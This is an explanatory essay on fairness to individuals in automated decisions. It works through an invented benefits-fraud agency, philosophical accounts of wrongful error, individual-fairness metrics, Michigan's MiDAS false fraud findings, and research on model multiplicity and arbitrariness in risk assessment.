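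Dworkin applies this to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed the government to stop a person's social security benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Dworkin thinks the Court made a serious mistake if it counted only bare harm on the claimant's side, as some lawyers think it did, because once Congress has given people a right to a benefit, taking it from them by mistake is an injustice as well as a hardship. But he doesn't say that the result was wrong, since the cost of hearings might outweigh the harm to claimants even when moral harm is included.

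Some invented figures show how this could change a decision. Suppose a hearing costs £150, and hearings for all 240 flagged claimants would clear 60 honest people. The hearings would cost £36,000 and avoid £24,000 of bare harm, at £400 per person cleared. They are worth the money only if the moral harm counts for at least another £200 per person. Dworkin doesn't put a price on moral harm, and thinks we can describe its weight only by saying which social gains would justify which risks. But suppose the state already spends £800 to prevent each similarly serious wrongful tax penalty. To be consistent, it should be willing to spend the £600 that hearings cost for each wrongful suspension they prevent.

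The account-number case requires no such calculation. Dworkin argues that if a more accurate procedure would cost society nothing, a court that refuses it must value the risk of injustice "at almost nothing". Also, once the agency knows about the quirk, the errors are no longer entirely accidental. Dworkin thinks framing somebody is worse than an honest mistake partly because the state deliberately exposes that person to a much greater risk of moral harm than other people face. An agency that knowingly kept stopping payments to people whose account numbers end in 7 would be doing something similar.

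A hearing may matter for another reason. Most of us would feel that the state had acted unjustly if it punished someone without a trial, even if we were certain that the person was guilty. Dworkin suggests that people should have a chance to be heard before the state officially reaches a conclusion that morally discredits them, but he leaves open exactly what harm they suffer if they don't. Stopping a payment for suspected fraud implies that the claimant is dishonest, whereas stopping it because the claimant now earns too much does not. So even the 160 people whom the agency rightly suspects may have a complaint if it never hears their side.

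Dworkin's reasoning gives less ground for faulting the bank. He discusses a British case in which objectors to a new road were not allowed to challenge the government's traffic forecasts, which turned out to be inaccurate. He finds no injustice in the mistake, because nobody had a right that the government not build the road. Nobody has a right to a loan either, so his reasoning leads to much the same verdict on the bank as Creel and Hellman's.

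### Ruling out that someone is an exception

Cen and Raghavan would require more of the bank. They argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, so a decision-maker should not assume that a model suits a particular person because it works well on average. Before making a decision that harms someone, the decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the more serious the harm, the more care it should take. There is a precedent in American criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime before imposing one.

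Whether a decision respects the right depends on how much harm it could do, how much relevant information the decision-maker used about the person, and how much uncertainty remained. Collecting more facts doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. A medical model that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer of them if it also has to match their height and weight at every age. Some things are unpredictable however much anyone knows, so no amount of information about a newborn baby could justify confining it for life because it might commit murder.

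This is a right to a careful decision, not a correct one. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate it even when the coin happened to be right, and a careful court can respect it and still make a mistake. The detained defendants can't prove what they would have done if released, but they only need to show that the court was not careful enough about the possibility that they would have stayed out of trouble.

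A high threshold, such as 0.8, would not achieve the same thing. A model could produce a score of 0.85 because 17 of 20 similar past claims were fraudulent, or because 17,000 of 20,000 were. Both scores exceed the threshold, but Cen and Raghavan would want the agency to be more cautious about the one based on 20 claims.

They also write that when the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception. This makes more sense as a rule about who has to prove what, like the presumption of innocence, than as a prediction, since two-thirds of the people the agency flags are fraudulent.

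Cen and Raghavan's main concern in *State v. Loomis* (2016) is the burden of proof. A Wisconsin court had consulted a risk assessment, whose method was a trade secret, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the assessment. Cen and Raghavan object that this left far too much for a defendant to prove, and that the court relied on the tool's accuracy, which is an average and doesn't show that the tool was suitable for Loomis.

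They suggest a procedure modelled on disparate-impact claims. The claimant would first show that the agency had not properly considered the harm, the relevant facts about the claimant or the uncertainty. The agency could reply that doing better would have required significant resources or disproportionately harmed other people. The claimant could still win by describing an alternative without those drawbacks. The honest claimant in the fixed-error system would have a good case, because the agency could delete the account numbers and telephone people before stopping their payments.

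Cen and Raghavan want the right to apply to banks too, since someone who can't get a loan may lose a house. They base it on dignity, understood as respect for what is particular about each person, but concede that dignity is too vague to settle cases by itself. Dignity also doesn't really explain why a bank that is free not to lend at all must investigate everyone it turns down. And they leave open how to measure harm, so it is unclear how much investigation would be enough. The proposal is more convincing for the state, because the agency already has a duty to pay honest claimants, and the three factors help determine how careful that duty requires it to be.

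### When an error is more than bad luck

The views differ most about the bank:

| View | A bank turns down a good borrower | An agency stops an honest person's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Creel and Hellman | Bad luck, unless the bank broke a promise or violated another right | A wrong if it violates the claimant's right to the payment |
| *When is automated decision making legitimate?* | A wrong if the stakes are high and the bank can't justify its method | A wrong if the method has no rational basis |
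| Dworkin | Usually bad luck, because nobody has a right to a loan | An injustice even if nobody was careless, and a further wrong if the procedure undervalued the risk |
| Cen and Raghavan | A wrong if the bank took too little care for the harm at stake | A wrong if the agency took too little care for the harm at stake |
| Narayanan | The assessment may be demeaning, whether or not it is correct | A wrong if the state denies what it owes everyone, such as an appeal |

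High stakes alone don't turn an error into a wrong, because a storm can destroy someone's home without wronging them. High stakes mean that a decision-maker should take more care, but only if it owes the person care at all. That is why the bank is the harder case. An avoidable error is easier to condemn than an unavoidable one, but Creel and Hellman would still ask to whom the bank owed the better decision. The lack of a hearing makes errors more likely when the person has information that the decision-maker lacks, and it may be a wrong in itself when the decision implies that the person was dishonest.

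All four conditions hold for the 80 people in the fixed-error system. They have a right to the payment and need it, the agency could easily have avoided the error, and nobody asked for their side. Suppose the agency deletes the account numbers and telephones everyone it still flags, but stops payments to 20 honest people anyway. It would still owe them the money, but Cen and Raghavan could accept that it had respected their rights. Dworkin would still call the result an injustice, though not a violation of their procedural rights.

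## Measuring and repairing mistakes about individuals

Somebody has to discover that honest people are losing their payments before the agency can delete the account numbers from its model. Comparing A with B won't reveal this, so the agency has to count all its mistakes, find out what people lose because of them, and determine which flagged claimants were honest.

### Checking a random sample

If the agency investigated all 240 flagged claims, it would learn that 80 were honest, but not how many frauds it had missed. It would do better to investigate a random quarter of the flagged claims and a random quarter of the unflagged ones. It would find about 20 honest claims among the 60 flagged and about 10 frauds among the 190 unflagged. Multiplying by four gives estimates of 80 wrong flags and 40 missed frauds. That implies about 800 honest claimants in total, so the false positive rate is 10%.

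These estimates are rough. The estimate of missed frauds has a standard deviation of about 11, so one sample might give 30 and another 50. The investigators also need to examine flagged and unflagged claims equally thoroughly, which is easier if nobody tells them which are which.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose 40 of the 80 honest people and 10 of the 160 fraudulent ones appeal, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. Then 80% of appeals succeed, although only a third of the flags were wrong. An agency that counted only successful appeals as mistakes would instead underestimate the number of mistakes, reporting 40 rather than 80.

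A sample can be enough to measure mistakes but not to correct them all. Only about 20 of the 80 honest people whose claims were flagged are in the sample of 60, so the agency would have to review the other 180 flagged claims to find and repay the rest.

The same mistake can also harm some people more than others. When a payment is wrongly stopped, someone with savings may only spend an hour on the phone, while someone else may lose their home, so investigators should ask what happened after the money stopped. An overall accuracy of 88% doesn't show these differences. This is one reason to want information about a system's accuracy for specific persons, which the EU's AI Act requires for some systems.

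### An index of unequal benefits

To compare imperfect systems, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow a measure of inequality from economics. They give each person a benefit, b, that depends on the decision the person received and the one they deserved:

b = predicted − actual + 1

At the benefits agency, "predicted" is 1 if the payment continues and "actual" is 1 if the claimant is honest. An honest person who loses a payment gets a benefit of 0, anyone the system classifies correctly gets 1, and a fraudulent claimant it misses gets 2. If μ is the mean benefit, the index is:

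I = ½ × mean of [(b/μ)² − 1]

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. Under the skewed system, 880 people get a benefit of 1, 80 get 0 and 40 get 2, so the mean benefit is 0.96 and the mean of the squares is 1.04. Dividing 1.04 by 0.96² gives 1.128, and the index is half the excess over 1, or 0.064.

The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. To find the between-group part, we replace each person's benefit with their group's average (1.00 in A and 0.92 in B) and recalculate the index. The table also includes the levelled-down version of the skewed system, which wrongly flags 60 honest people in each group, and a policy of flagging nobody.

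| System | Honest people flagged | Frauds missed | Index | Part between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 80 | 40 | 0.064 | 0.0009 |
| Fixed-error | 80 | 40 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Skewed, levelled down | 120 | 40 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Lottery (expected) | 192 | 152 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 200 | 0.056 | 0 |

Only 1.4% of the skewed system's inequality is between A and B. Speicher and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on ProPublica's data about 5,786 defendants. As they varied the threshold, the index rose to almost 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01. When they made one of a model's error rates more equal between white and non-white defendants, inequality among the white defendants increased, and total inequality also increased at some settings. They conclude that methods for equalising groups may address only a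 small fraction of a system's unfairness.

The levelled-down system supports their warning, because it closes every gap between the groups but raises the index to 0.091.

But the 1.4% is a poor guide to how much the gap between A and B matters. If all 80 wrong flags fell on B, the index would still be 0.064, and the part between groups would be only about 5% of it. The share is small because most people in both groups get the right decision, so the groups' average benefits stay close together however unevenly the mistakes fall. The share also depends on how finely we divide people. Speicher and colleagues prove that it never falls when we split groups further, and it reaches 100% when every person is a separate group. The index is designed to ignore who gets which benefit, so it can't reflect past discrimination against B. It shows that most of the inequality in benefits is among people in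 the same group. We can conclude that most of the unfairness is there too only if we assume that unfairness is nothing more than unequal benefits.

The index is also an awkward measure of mistakes about individuals. Flagging nobody gets the best score in the table, despite 200 errors. If the fixed-error system caught the 40 frauds it misses, its index would fall to 0.043, almost as low as the 0.040 it would reach by clearing 40 of the 80 honest people it flags. Yet catching more frauds does not help an honest person who has lost a payment. Speicher and colleagues allow other benefit values, and an agency could choose ones that put more weight on honest people. But a person who was wrongly flagged is complaining about the mistake, not about inequality, and the number of honest people who lost a payment, together with the harm this did them, measures that more directly.

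### Treating similar people similarly

The best-known definition of fairness to individuals compares people with each other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) observed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a system could accept people from each group at the same rate and still treat individuals very unfairly. For example, a college might choose carefully among white applicants but fill the places for Black applicants at random.

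Dwork and colleagues therefore require that similar people get similar predictions. Let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how different two people are for the purposes of the decision, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. A system is individually fair if, for every pair of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are a flag and no flag, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a flag. When two claimants are 0.05 apart and one has a 10% chance of a flag, the other's chance must be between 5% and 15%.

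Suppose the distance between any two honest claimants is 0 and the distance between an honest and a fraudulent one is 1. The fixed-error system then violates the condition, because it always flags an honest person whose account number ends in 7 and never flags an honest person whose number ends in 6. The condition therefore detects a fault that a group audit misses. The noisy system satisfies the condition, because every honest claimant has the same 10% chance of being flagged. The lottery also satisfies it, since, as Dwork and colleagues point out, any system that gives everyone the same chances does.

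A system can even be individually fair while being wrong about everyone. Speicher and colleagues note that if we reverse every decision of an individually fair system, the differences between people's chances stay the same size, so the reversed system is also individually fair. Reversing a perfect fraud detector would stop payments to all 800 honest claimants and pay all 200 fraudulent ones.

Among the systems that satisfy the condition, Dwork and colleagues would choose the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision-maker. An agency that wanted to catch fraud would therefore be very unlikely to choose a detector that flags honest people and clears fraudulent ones. But this protects honest people only to the extent that the agency includes harm to them when it calculates its own losses.

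Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly can't define fairness. In one example, a college's software recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, the developers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Both tools meet the condition because they treat everyone alike, but everyone they assess still has a complaint.

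A defender of the condition could reply that the rejected applicants suffer an injustice rather than unfairness, because some writers use "fairness" only for complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's. Fleisher answers that the applicants would naturally call their treatment unfair, and that many theories count treatment as fair only if the decision-maker can justify it to the person affected. Even if the defender is right about the word, the condition still permits clearly wrong decisions, so an agency can't rely on it to show that its system is acceptable.

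*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out two further problems with the distance function: people disagree about what makes two individuals similar, and similarity would be difficult to measure even if they agreed. Some researchers propose learning the function from human judges. Fleisher objects that averaging many judges' opinions removes their random disagreements but not the prejudices they share.

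Choosing the function also requires a moral judgement about which differences should count. Fleisher imagines one university that counts race against Black applicants, because racism there makes them less likely to succeed, and another that adds points to their test scores to make up for disadvantages. Each university could write a distance function under which it treats similar people similarly. The benefits agency could do the same. The account numbers predicted fraud in its training data, so if its function treated them as relevant, the fixed-error system would count as treating similar people similarly.

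The definition has one practical advantage for a claimant. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) notes that two people are enough to prove a violation. A rejected student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades, whereas a gap in error rates proves nothing about any particular student. But the comparison doesn't establish which decision was wrong. If an agency pays one of 100 similar claimants and refuses the other 99, the quickest way to satisfy the definition is to refuse that one too.

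### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Many researchers assume that a system has to trade individual fairness against group fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as often mathematically incompatible. If scores are generally lower in one group, equal acceptance rates may require a lower threshold for that group, so two people with the same score can get different decisions.

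Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. Suppose a college believes that disadvantage lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It could aim for equal admission rates or treat an applicant from A with 1,500 points as similar to one from B with 1,600. Both policies rest on the same belief about what caused the gap. A conflict appears when the college demands equal rates because it thinks the gap is unjust but measures similarity with unadjusted scores, as if the gap were just.

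Binns is persuasive about what the college should decide first, but the mathematical results matter to an institution that can't choose its own measure of similarity, for example because a regulator has fixed it. And an adjustment based on a group's average will be wrong for some members of the group, such as an applicant from A whose parents paid for a tutor.

Binns distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own facts. An individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it generalises about people. An honest claimant may need somebody to consider a fact that isn't in the file.

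### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. By 2015 the agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than predicting from past cases. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the rules in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud, although it had no way to determine intent. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false statement was unintentional.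 The software then demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and the state could collect the debt from tax refunds and wages.

A person could trigger this process by reporting their income accurately. According to Justia's summary of an earlier appeal in the case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS found fraud whenever someone who had earned money during a quarter reported no income for any week of it. That would include someone who worked in January, lost the job and correctly reported no income in March.

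Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had already stopped claiming benefits when the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, but an unread message is very weak evidence of fraud.

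The Associated Press reported in 2017 that a review had found 93% of the computer's fraud findings to be wrong. This is a share of the accusations, so the system's precision was 7%. Open Minds, in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), gives a similar error rate of 92%, but that figure comes from appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. As the invented agency's appeals showed, the error rate among appeals may be very different from the rate among all accusations.

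The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle a federal lawsuit, Michigan agreed to suspend collection and review the earlier findings. It later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The state also repaid people, but by then some had lost homes or cars or gone bankrupt. Carr reports that many still fail credit checks.

A second lawsuit sought compensation for those losses. In October 2022, after its Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to damages, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, roughly one in 13 of the people wrongly accused. The settlement averages less than $7,000 per plaintiff before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some wrongly accused people would get nothing, because eligibility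 depended on when the state first took their money.

In 2023, however, a federal appeals court ruled against Cahoo and three others, who had sought damages from two of the agency's supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw). The court said the agency had sent the four claimants notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money, and it found no clearly established law against such a procedure. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The district court had found that many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

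Because MiDAS used explicit rules, anyone who read them could have seen that it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. A trained model's mistakes are usually harder to spot. But the agency's other failings, such as poor notice and automatic penalties, would have been just as harmful if a predictive model had chosen whom to accuse. If the agency had trained a model on MiDAS's findings, the model would have learned to label people who don't answer questionnaires as fraudulent.

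### Wrong flags in British housing benefit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a predictive model to select housing benefit claims for review. In June 2024 The Guardian published official figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. About two-thirds of the claims the model marked as high-risk over three years were correct, and more than 200,000 people faced an unnecessary investigation. In a pilot, 64% of the flagged claims had been incorrect, so the model was only about half as precise in use. An agency therefore can't rely on a sample it checked before launch to predict how precise a model will be in use.

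The model's precision of about a third was far better than MiDAS's 7%, and a flag led to a review instead of an automatic finding of fraud. If a claim has a one-in-three chance of being incorrect, reviewing it does less expected harm than leaving it alone as long as an unnecessary review is less than half as bad as a missed mistake. That may well be true if the claimant just has to send in some payslips. But precision alone can't show whether the model is useful. If a third of the unflagged claims were also incorrect, the department could have done just as well by choosing claims at random.

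### Choosing a remedy

Correcting the data is the best remedy when the cause is known. Deleting the account numbers would help every honest person the fixed-error system flags because of those numbers, including people who would never appeal. Correcting one claimant's file doesn't help anyone else with the same problem. Neither correction restores money the agency has already withheld.

Notice and a hearing can bring out facts that the file lacks, but only if they come before the payment stops and the claimant understands the accusation and is able to respond. If 60 of the 80 honest people answer a letter, the agency can clear them, but it must still decide what to do about the other 20. Michigan treated silence as proof of fraud. An agency could instead keep paying until an investigator finds some evidence, which would protect people who didn't answer because they had moved house or were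 in hospital.

Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer repeats what the computer did. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same rules as MiDAS. A consultant had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations and to require a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed. That would have been better than no review, but it would have made agreeing with the computer easier than disagreeing. Reviewers need new information, enough time, and the power to clear someone without giving more justification than they would for an accusation.

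Raising the threshold can protect wrongly flagged people even when nobody can identify them individually. Suppose that 240 people are flagged, 120 with a score of 0.9 and 120 with a score of 0.43, and that 108 of the first group and 52 of the second committed fraud. If the agency raises the threshold to 0.5, it will wrongly flag 12 honest people instead of 80 but miss 52 more frauds. This is worthwhile if stopping an honest person's payment is more than about three-quarters as bad as missing a fraud. The 12 honest people still flagged have the same complaint as before. This remedy was not available for MiDAS, which had no score to which a threshold could be applied.

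Compensation is for harm that the agency can no longer prevent. Repaying a benefit doesn't cover late fees or bring back a lost house. A duty to compensate can also encourage an agency to fix its system. If each wrongful suspension costs a claimant £400, compensating for all 80 would cost the agency £32,000 a year, far more than deleting a column of data. But the incentive is weak if the agency pays only people who sue, and Michigan's plaintiffs waited almost nine years.

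Sometimes the right remedy is to stop predicting. A court that detains defendants with a 70% risk of reoffending can't compensate those who would not have reoffended, because it can't identify them. More hearings won't help if the remaining uncertainty is about what defendants would have done if released. If a 70% risk is not enough to justify detention, the court should stop detaining people on that basis. The benefits agency has an easier choice, because it could stop using the model to suspend payments and still investigate claims in other ways.

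Equalising error rates between the groups would not repair any of these mistakes. The fixed-error system already has equal error rates, and the 80 honest people it harmed still need their money.

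## When chance in building or running a model decides a case

Deleting a column of data wouldn't help the 80 or so honest people whom the noisy system flags in an average year, because it flags them by chance. Few agencies would knowingly buy a system that flagged people at random, but chance is usually harder to see than that. Much of it enters while developers are building a model, and the finished model may then give a claimant the same answer every time it runs.

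### Where chance enters

Chance affects a model as soon as developers choose the training data, because a different sample of past claims would have produced a slightly different model. Many training methods also use random numbers. A neural network starts from random settings, for instance, and a random forest grows each of its decision trees from a random selection of past cases. The random numbers depend on a starting value called a seed, so changing the seed from 42 to 43 can produce a different model from the same data.

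Developers often can't use accuracy to choose among the resulting models, because several may be about equally accurate but decide some individuals' cases differently. This is called model multiplicity. If two models each decide 12% of claimants' cases wrongly, and never the same cases, they disagree on 24% of cases. Those claimants would have got the opposite decision if the agency had picked the other model.

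Language models add more chance when they answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness designers intend from the randomness they don't. By design, a language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. The unintended randomness comes from the hardware and software that run the model, and it remains even at temperature zero.

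Intended randomness can decide who gets a job interview. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports a test in which several models scored the same 572 CVs seven times. The shortlist changed by up to 18% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% with GPT-6 Luna. An employer can't prevent this by setting the temperature to zero, because models that reason before they answer accept only the default temperature. Some of the instability came from coarse scores, which left applicants tied at the cut-off. Of two systems built specifically for decisions, one was completely deterministic and the other nearly so.

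In another hiring test, *AgentFairBench* (2026), the main model returned a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical calls. The researchers did not control that model's temperature, but estimated it at roughly 0.85 by checking how often a model on their own computer repeated its output at six known temperatures. Setting the temperature to zero, where users can, reduces this variation, but not always enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge the same cases repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

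Padding can be an unintended source of chance. Computers often process texts in batches and add blanks to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained small text classifiers, some of them built on GPT-2, an early language model. In the GPT-2 classifiers, the blanks came first and pushed the real words into later positions, so the model in effect received a different text. Changing only the padding changed about one in five of the labels these classifiers assigned. If the padding depends on the longest text in the batch, a person's result can depend on whose file the computer processes alongside theirs. Counting only the real words when numbering positions removed the effect.

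Operators also choose the numerical precision at which a model runs. Zhang and Chu ran a language model with 24 billion parameters on census records, first with high-precision arithmetic and then in a common compressed format. The model classified 45% of people as employed at high precision and 54% when compressed, so at least nine decisions in every 100 changed. The compressed version also passed a test for equal treatment of the sexes that the high-precision version had failed, although Zhang and Chu don't conclude that compression made the model fairer.

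### How often two models agree about one person

To find out how much chance affects a particular person, developers can train many models in the same way and compare their decisions. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure called self-consistency, which is the probability that two models produced by the same training process agree about a given person. Suppose B models vote on a claim, with B₀ votes to pay and B₁ to flag. There are B(B − 1)/2 ways to pick two of the models, and B₀ × B₁ of those pairs disagree. Therefore:

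SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If 100 models split 90 to 10, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.82. If they split evenly, 2,500 pairs disagree and self-consistency is about 0.5, which is the lowest value possible with many models and the rate at which two coin tosses match.

The measure also works for repeated runs of one system. If a system flags someone with probability p each time, their self-consistency over many runs is 1 − 2p(1 − p). The agency's four systems give these values:

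| System | Honest claimant | Fraudulent claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-error | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Lottery | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The formula doesn't include what the claimant actually did. The agency could therefore calculate self-consistency for every claimant without investigating anyone or relying on past findings that may reflect prejudice. But, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect score of 1 doesn't mean that a decision is right. The skewed and fixed-error systems score 1 even for the honest people they flag.

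A high score can even hide the effect of chance in the training data. Developers usually have only one set of past cases, so they simulate new sets by bootstrapping, which means drawing cases from the original set at random, with replacement. If the agency retrained the fixed-error system this way, nearly every redrawn set would contain the same coincidence about account numbers. The models trained on those sets would learn it too, so the agency would need new claims to detect it.

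### Half the defendants in the COMPAS data

Cooper and colleagues applied the measure to the data on American defendants that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. They trained 101 random forests on redrawn sets of cases, tested them all on the same defendants, and repeated this with ten different divisions of the data. About half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests differed from the majority prediction. Nearly a quarter of the defendants had a self-consistency close to 0.5. About half the forests predicted that these defendants would reoffend and half that they would not, so the prediction would have depended on which forest was used.

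Comparing overall accuracy by race would not have revealed this. The forests' average error rate was 36.9% for non-white defendants and 35.9% for white ones, and self-consistency was distributed almost identically in the two groups. In the census income data that Chen and colleagues also used, however, predictions were noticeably less consistent for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues also argue that most of the standard datasets in fairness research are close to fair once we look at many models instead of one, and that earlier studies often mistook the quirks of a single model for a disparity between groups. For the COMPAS forests, they report a gap of only two percentage points in false positives. However, their figures for false positives and false negatives add up to the overall error rate, so they must be shares of everyone in the group. The false positive rate is usually defined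 as a share of the people who did not reoffend, and by that definition the same figures give rates of about 35% for non-white defendants and 26% for white ones. This larger gap weakens the claim that the disparity between groups nearly vanishes, but it doesn't affect the finding that chance decides many cases.

Their remedy is to have the models vote and to decide a case only when enough of them agree. An ordinary majority vote would decide a case on a split of 51 to 50. If the required self-consistency is 0.75, a panel of 101 models decides only when 14 or fewer disagree with the majority. In a second version, each of the 101 votes is the majority vote of a group of 51 models.

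| Method on the COMPAS data | Defendants left undecided | Error rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A single forest, on average | None | 36–37% |
| Vote of 101 forests | About 54% | 23–24% |
| Vote of 101 groups of forests | About 11% | 30–32% |

Much of the improvement comes from skipping the hard cases. In the census data, the error rate was close to 40% among the people the panel left undecided, compared with 17% for a single forest across everyone. Declining to predict for the undecided group seems right, but someone still has to decide their cases. If a court passed more than half its defendants to judges, it would replace the forests' noise with the judges' noise, which the federal sentencing audit showed can be large.

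The grouped version leaves fewer people undecided, but not necessarily because it has better evidence about them. Suppose 60% of single forests would classify a defendant one way and 40% the other. If the forests in a group of 51 voted independently, about 93% of such groups would reach the majority's classification. The defendant's self-consistency would rise from 0.52 to about 0.86, and the grouped version would now make a decision, with no better evidence about the defendant than before.

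Leaving people undecided can also widen a gap between groups. Single forests predicted that 48% of non-white and 35% of white defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who received a prediction from the simple panel, the figures were 46% and 21%.

### Why models for Catalan prisons agreed more

A more recent study by Singh and Castillo (2026), *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement. They looked for possible replacements for RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and conditions of imprisonment. Using data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, they found 78 similarly accurate models. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed in nearly 70% of cases.

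Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest possible agreement between models. Models disagree most when their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, so that about the same share of the models misjudges each person. With many models and an average error rate of L, two of them must still agree at least 1 − 2L(1 − L) of the time. This minimum is 79% for the invented agency's error rate of 12%, and about 54% for an error rate of about 35%, which is typical of the simple scoring models from which Singh and Castillo began their search. The observed agreement of 91% was far above the 79% minimum because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

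The 78 models gave quite different weights to facts about a prisoner's history and progress, yet they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. An agency can have many good models to choose from even when chance decides only a small share of its cases, so it has to measure how often the models' decisions differ.

The COMPAS forests had a similar error rate, and so about the same theoretical minimum, which means accuracy can't explain why they disagreed so much more. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own models disagreed less partly because they had to meet additional requirements. A prisoner's progress could never raise the risk score, and error rates had to be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. These requirements would have excluded many of the models that other studies count.

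The type of model probably mattered too. RisCanvi and the proposed replacements add up points for each fact, much as logistic regression does, while a forest combines many branching rules. When Cooper and colleagues used logistic regression on the COMPAS data, their simple panel left 22–23% of defendants undecided, less than half the share with forests.

The two studies also differed in that Cooper and colleagues redrew the training data for every model, whereas all 78 Catalan models came from searches on the same data. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches on artificial data. Half the cases were pure toss-ups, so a good method should produce models that split evenly on them. Much of this disagreement was missing even among 10,000 models trained on one fixed set of cases,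 but most of it appeared among 200 models trained on redrawn sets. The 91% figure therefore probably overstates how stable the Catalan predictions would be if the prisons had happened to have different records.

### Giving people the lowest of several scores

Singh and Castillo propose dealing with the remaining disagreement by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. When the outcome is yes or no, one favourable model is enough to clear someone. They base this on the legal principle that doubts should favour the accused, and note that Spanish prison law requires a judgement of probability before release. Prisoners can't see that an equally good model would have given them a lower score, so the policy gives them that score without their having to appeal.

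On the people released in 2019, it had these results:

| | Single scoring model, on average | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The test included 1,881 people, 29% of whom later reoffended. The policy would have spared roughly 200 people a wrong high-risk prediction but missed about 77 more people who reoffended. It would still have missed far fewer than the current RisCanvi model, which had a false negative rate of 84%.

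The gain in accuracy may have little to do with the disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo could include people released in 2015–2018 who had already returned to prison, but not those who hadn't, because the five years needed to confirm that someone had stayed out hadn't passed. About 55% of the people in the training data had therefore reoffended, nearly twice the share in the test data. Models trained this way will tend to overestimate risk, so any policy that lowers scores will look good. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason for the policy's success. A single model with a higher threshold might have done as well.

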